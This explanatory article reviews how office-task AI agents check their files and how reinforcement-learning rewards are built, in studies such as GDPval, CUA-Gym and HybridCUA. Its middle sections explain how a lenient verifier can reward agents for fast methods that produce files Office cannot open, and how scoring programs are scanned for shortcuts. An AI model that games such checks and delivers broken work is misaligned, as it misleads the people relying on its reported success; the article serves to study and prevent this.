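In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues tested whether better instructions would improve GPT-5's work on GDPval. Before this, more than half of its PDFs contained black squares. The new instructions required GPT-5 to convert every document, deck and workbook to images with LibreOffice, look at each page, and fix any text that was cut off or overlapping. GPT-5 also had to run code to look for blank pages, and open each file before submitting it to check that it wasn't corrupted.

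The share of agents that inspected their files this way rose from 15 to 97 percent. The black squares disappeared, and serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86 to 64 percent. Human experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often.

Inspection probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The instructions also banned emojis, unusual bullet points and a special hyphen that many fonts lack. An agent that followed that rule could have avoided many black squares without looking at a page. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave the agents limited internet access and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts at each task. If half of all attempts had a visible fault, and the faults were independent, all four would have it only about 6 percent of the time. A judge that noticed the fault could avoid it the other 94 percent of the time.

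The limits of inspection are clearer in the PowerPoint result, where nearly all the agents looked at their work but serious errors remained common.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a client could open the files. The instructions don't name a program for the final corruption check, and the images came from LibreOffice, which opens documents with the renamed prefix.

### What agents' own checks can catch

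Anthropic's instructions for Word documents include a validation script that is much stricter about markup. The 2025 version checks the XML against the schema and looks for duplicate identifiers and broken relationships. It also checks that the document declares every prefix listed in Ignorable, so it would catch the renamed prefix. When an agent edits an existing document, the script ignores schema errors that were already in the original, so that markup generated by Word doesn't count against the agent.

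*HybridCUA* uses a simpler check. Under its instructions for LibreOffice files, the agent edits the file with openpyxl, python-docx or python-pptx, reads it again with the same library, and stops. In the Word example, the agent replaces "OLD" with "NEW", saves the document, and confirms that "OLD" no longer appears in its paragraphs. This catches a failed save or a missed edit, but if the library writes a faulty file, it can usually still read that file without an error.

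The instructions also forbid the agent from reopening the office program, because LibreOffice may still have the old version open and offer to recover it, which could overwrite the agent's work. But the agent then misses any error that LibreOffice would have shown. It could avoid both problems by converting a copy of the file without opening a window.

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
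|---|---|---|
| GDPval instructions: convert with LibreOffice and look | Missing files, badly damaged archives, cut-off text | Faults that LibreOffice tolerates |
| Anthropic's validation script for Word documents | Schema errors, duplicate identifiers, undeclared prefixes | Word's unwritten rules, poor layout |
| Anthropic's recalculation script for workbooks | Formula errors, files that LibreOffice can't open | Wrong totals without an error, faults that only Excel rejects |
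| HybridCUA: read the file again with the same library | Failed saves, missing edits | Most faults in markup that the library doesn't examine |

None of these checks opens the file in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. An agent on a Linux server can still catch many of the faults that opening it there would reveal by both validating the markup and looking at the pages, because each check catches faults that the other misses.

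Patwardhan and colleagues ran their experiment only on GPT-5, so their inspection rates don't apply to current models. Newer agents check their work, but often through code. The trained HybridCUA agent used the command line for 98.4 percent of its verification steps. In one task it set an essay's line spacing with python-docx, then reopened the saved file with code to check the spacing and font size.

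A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, checked its work more thoroughly while producing training examples for HybridCUA. It changed the background of two slides through LibreOffice's programming interface, compared the open presentation with the saved XML, and confirmed that the other four slides were unchanged.

### How a lenient reward could teach bad habits

In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts the same task several times, and a verifier scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. A common method calculates each attempt's advantage like this:

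```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to correct a sentence in a Word document. In four, it edits the XML with ElementTree, making the right correction but breaking the prefix. In the other four, it uses LibreOffice's menus. Two of those attempts succeed and two run out of time.

A verifier that uses python-docx gives a reward of 1 to all four ElementTree attempts and to two of the LibreOffice attempts. A verifier that also requires the document to open in Word gives the ElementTree attempts nothing. The average advantages are then:

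| Method | Attempts with the right text | Verifier uses python-docx | Verifier also opens the file in Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the XML with ElementTree | 4 of 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Click through LibreOffice | 2 of 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

With the python-docx reward, training makes the model more likely to use the method that produces unusable files. The verifier rewards a faster method that happens to cause the broken prefix, not the prefix itself. If both methods had succeeded every time, all the advantages would have been zero and training would have favored neither method.

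Training can change an agent's methods in ways that nobody planned. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that their agent learned to combine several clicks or keystrokes in one turn, which shortened its attempts by 33 to 45 percent. They attribute this to the limit on steps in each attempt, which meant that agents that combined actions finished more often and earned higher rewards.

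The harm from a lenient reward depends on how a model already edits files. A model that makes nearly all its edits with python-docx, which keeps prefixes intact, may produce few broken files for training to reward. The risk is greater for agents that often edit XML directly.

### How CUA-Gym builds its rewards

CUA-Gym is a collection of 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate a computer, including many in LibreOffice. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to write both the tasks and the programs that score them. One task asks for column D of a spreadsheet to show euros with two decimals and a thousands separator. For a task like this, the process works as follows:

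1. One agent writes scripts that create the starting workbook and a correctly finished version, each on its own virtual machine.
2. A second agent writes the scoring program. It can inspect both machines but can't read the first agent's scripts, so it has to check the task itself rather than copy the steps used to build the answer.
3. The scoring program must give the starting workbook 0 and the finished one 1.
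4. Software scans the scoring program for shortcuts, such as giving points just because a file exists.

The agents have up to five rounds to meet these conditions. Several language models then vote on whether the task is sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it. A separate model judges a screenshot of the result, and if its judgment differs greatly from the scoring program's, the task goes back for revision.

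This process can expose a verifier that is too strict or too loose about content, but it doesn't require the agents to test the verifier on a damaged file. Both the starting and finished workbooks are supposed to be sound, so a verifier can meet every condition and still accept a workbook that Excel would reject. It would be useful to add deliberately corrupted files, as Jiang and colleagues did when they tested the DocOps verifiers.

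The scan also rejects any scoring program that launches another program, because Wang and colleagues consider the results hard to reproduce and easy to fake. The rule is a reasonable precaution against cheating, but it rules out the usual way of converting a file with LibreOffice during scoring.

Both agents receive instructions for each application, which recommend openpyxl for spreadsheets and python-docx for Word documents. The instructions end with a list of "bitter lessons" about problems found during development, such as the confusing ways document libraries inherit styles. Wang and colleagues add a lesson when the same failure keeps appearing among rejected tasks. A fault that openpyxl accepts is unlikely to cause a rejection, and so unlikely to become a lesson.

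HybridCUA, which builds on CUA-Gym's tasks, has its own list of openpyxl lessons. For example, openpyxl can't build a pivot table, so the agent should calculate the summary in Python and write it to an ordinary sheet. Color codes need two extra characters at the start, and sheet names with spaces need quotation marks in formulas. These lessons help an agent produce the right cells, but they don't cover whether Excel will open the workbook.

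Training on CUA-Gym raised a smaller model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, from 54.5 to 62.1 percent, and a larger model's from 62.2 to 72.6 percent. These agents work mainly by clicking and typing, so LibreOffice saves most of their office files and damaged packages should be rare. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some scoring programs may still be too loose, and that a score based on the final state can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive one that ends in the same state.

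### A bonus for using the command line

The risk is greater in HybridCUA because its agent can both click and run code. More than half of its 3,000 training tasks involve LibreOffice's spreadsheet, document or presentation programs. An attempt earns 1 point for success, plus 0.1 if the agent also makes the preferred choice about whether to use the command line.

To find the preferred approach, the HybridCUA researchers had Qwen3.8-27B attempt each task 16 times with clicks only, 16 times with commands only, and 16 times with both. They chose the approach with the highest success rate. If two rates were within 5 percentage points, they usually chose the approach that needed fewer steps.

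The verifiers probably read office files the same way CUA-Gym's do, since the researchers built on its pipeline. If so, a lenient verifier could influence training twice, by counting damaged files as successes when the researchers decide which approach is best and again when the agent practices. A fast script that damages files could then earn the bonus as well as the point for success.

The agent also receives a penalty when a command fails. With the penalty, 11.5 percent of commands failed at the end of training, compared with 16.5 percent without it. But Python reports no error when ElementTree saves a document with a broken prefix, so that command would count as a success.

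The bonus led the trained agent to use the command line more often, for 64.0 percent of its steps compared with 58.9 percent when the researchers removed the bonus. Its overall success rate on OSWorld was 53.6 percent, up from 38.8 percent for the original model when it could only click. The results don't include how many of its files would open in Microsoft Office, so it is unknown whether the extra use of commands damaged any of them.

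### Nobody has tested a reward for opening in Office

No published experiment appears to have trained a model with a reward based on whether its files open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. The argument that lenient rewards teach agents to make broken files is therefore plausible but untested. WordInferBench and SheetAlign use Office to evaluate agents, not to train them.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks. One would get its reward from a Python library, while the other would also have to produce files that open in Office. Researchers would then open both models' files in Office and count the failures.

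Such a test could take fairly little machine time. HybridCUA's training used about 64 attempts per update, or roughly 7,700 over 120 updates. At 20 seconds per file, one Windows machine could open one file from each attempt in about 43 hours, and ten machines could do it in a little over four.

Whether the file opens should be only part of the reward. If it were the whole reward, the model could get full marks by returning the client's file unchanged. CUA-Gym prevents this by requiring the starting file to score 0.

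### Editing inside Excel

An agent can avoid most packaging faults by never writing the package itself. In *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026), agents edited workbooks already open in Excel. They wrote short programs for Office.js, Microsoft's interface for Office add-ins, and Excel carried out the changes.

Excel also calculates the formulas and rejects some mistakes immediately. If the agent tries to give two tables the same name, Excel rejects the duplicate, and the agent can choose another name. If the agent edits the XML directly, the duplicate might go unnoticed until the client finds it.

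Gao and colleagues used one agent to edit workbooks and another to grade them. A third agent rewrote the instructions of the other two in turn, based on what had gone wrong. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.8, stayed the same. Accuracy on a set of spreadsheet tasks rose from 72.6 to 84.7 percent. On GDPval tasks that required an Excel workbook, the win rate against human professionals rose from 47.6 to 52.2 percent. This smaller gain is less certain because there were only 49 test tasks.

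The new instructions suggest which problems remain when Excel writes the file. One tells the agent to edit the workbook instead of explaining which formula the user should enter. Another warns that a date without the right format appears as a number, such as 45841 instead of 7/3/2025. The agent must also check for cut-off headings and images that cover data. A workbook with any of these faults can open without a warning.

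The final grading instructions give a corrupt or empty workbook a score of zero. However, the grader inspects files with Python and screenshots, and Gao and colleagues don't report how often a workbook failed to open. The claim that this approach produces fewer damaged files is based on how the approach works, not on a measured failure rate.

The main disadvantage is that the agent can deliver only the open workbook. If a GDPval task also requires a Word memo or a PDF, the agent writes the content on a worksheet and mentions the limitation. The grading instructions allow this, and the grader judges the best substitute possible in Excel. A client who needed a memo to send to a customer would still have to make one from the worksheet.

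### Should agents use code or click?

An agent can also work inside an office program by looking at the screen and clicking. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* compared this approach with coding, using the same model, Kimi K2.6, in three versions of an agent system. One version could only write code, another could only control the screen, and a hybrid could do both. The researchers ran all three on their own benchmark of long office tasks and on OSWorld's shorter LibreOffice tasks. Scores are out of 100:

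| Agent | OmegaUse-OfficeVal | OSWorld office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 14.41 | 55.62 |
| Hybrid | 13.77 | 77.58 |
| Screen control only | 0.78 | 68.90 |

Screen control was almost useless on the long tasks, which take a person more than two hours on average. The researchers suggest that small errors, such as clicking slightly off target, build up over the many steps an agent has to take. On the shorter tasks, however, screen control beat coding by 13 points, and the hybrid did best. The researchers warn against concluding that coding can replace screen control in general.

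Coding and the hybrid differ by only 0.64 points across the 100 long tasks, which is too little to settle which is better. The order could easily change if the researchers repeated the test. The scores also don't show which approach produced more damaged files, because a file can lose points or fail the benchmark's gate for many other reasons.

Gao and colleagues' agents also wrote code, but Excel ran it and saved the workbook, so the poor result for screen control isn't a good argument against their method. An agent can do the same in Word or PowerPoint through COM, or in LibreOffice through its own programming interface. The agent then has the precision of code, and an office program writes the file. The comparison didn't test this approach separately, so it can't show whether such an agent would beat one that edits files with Python libraries.
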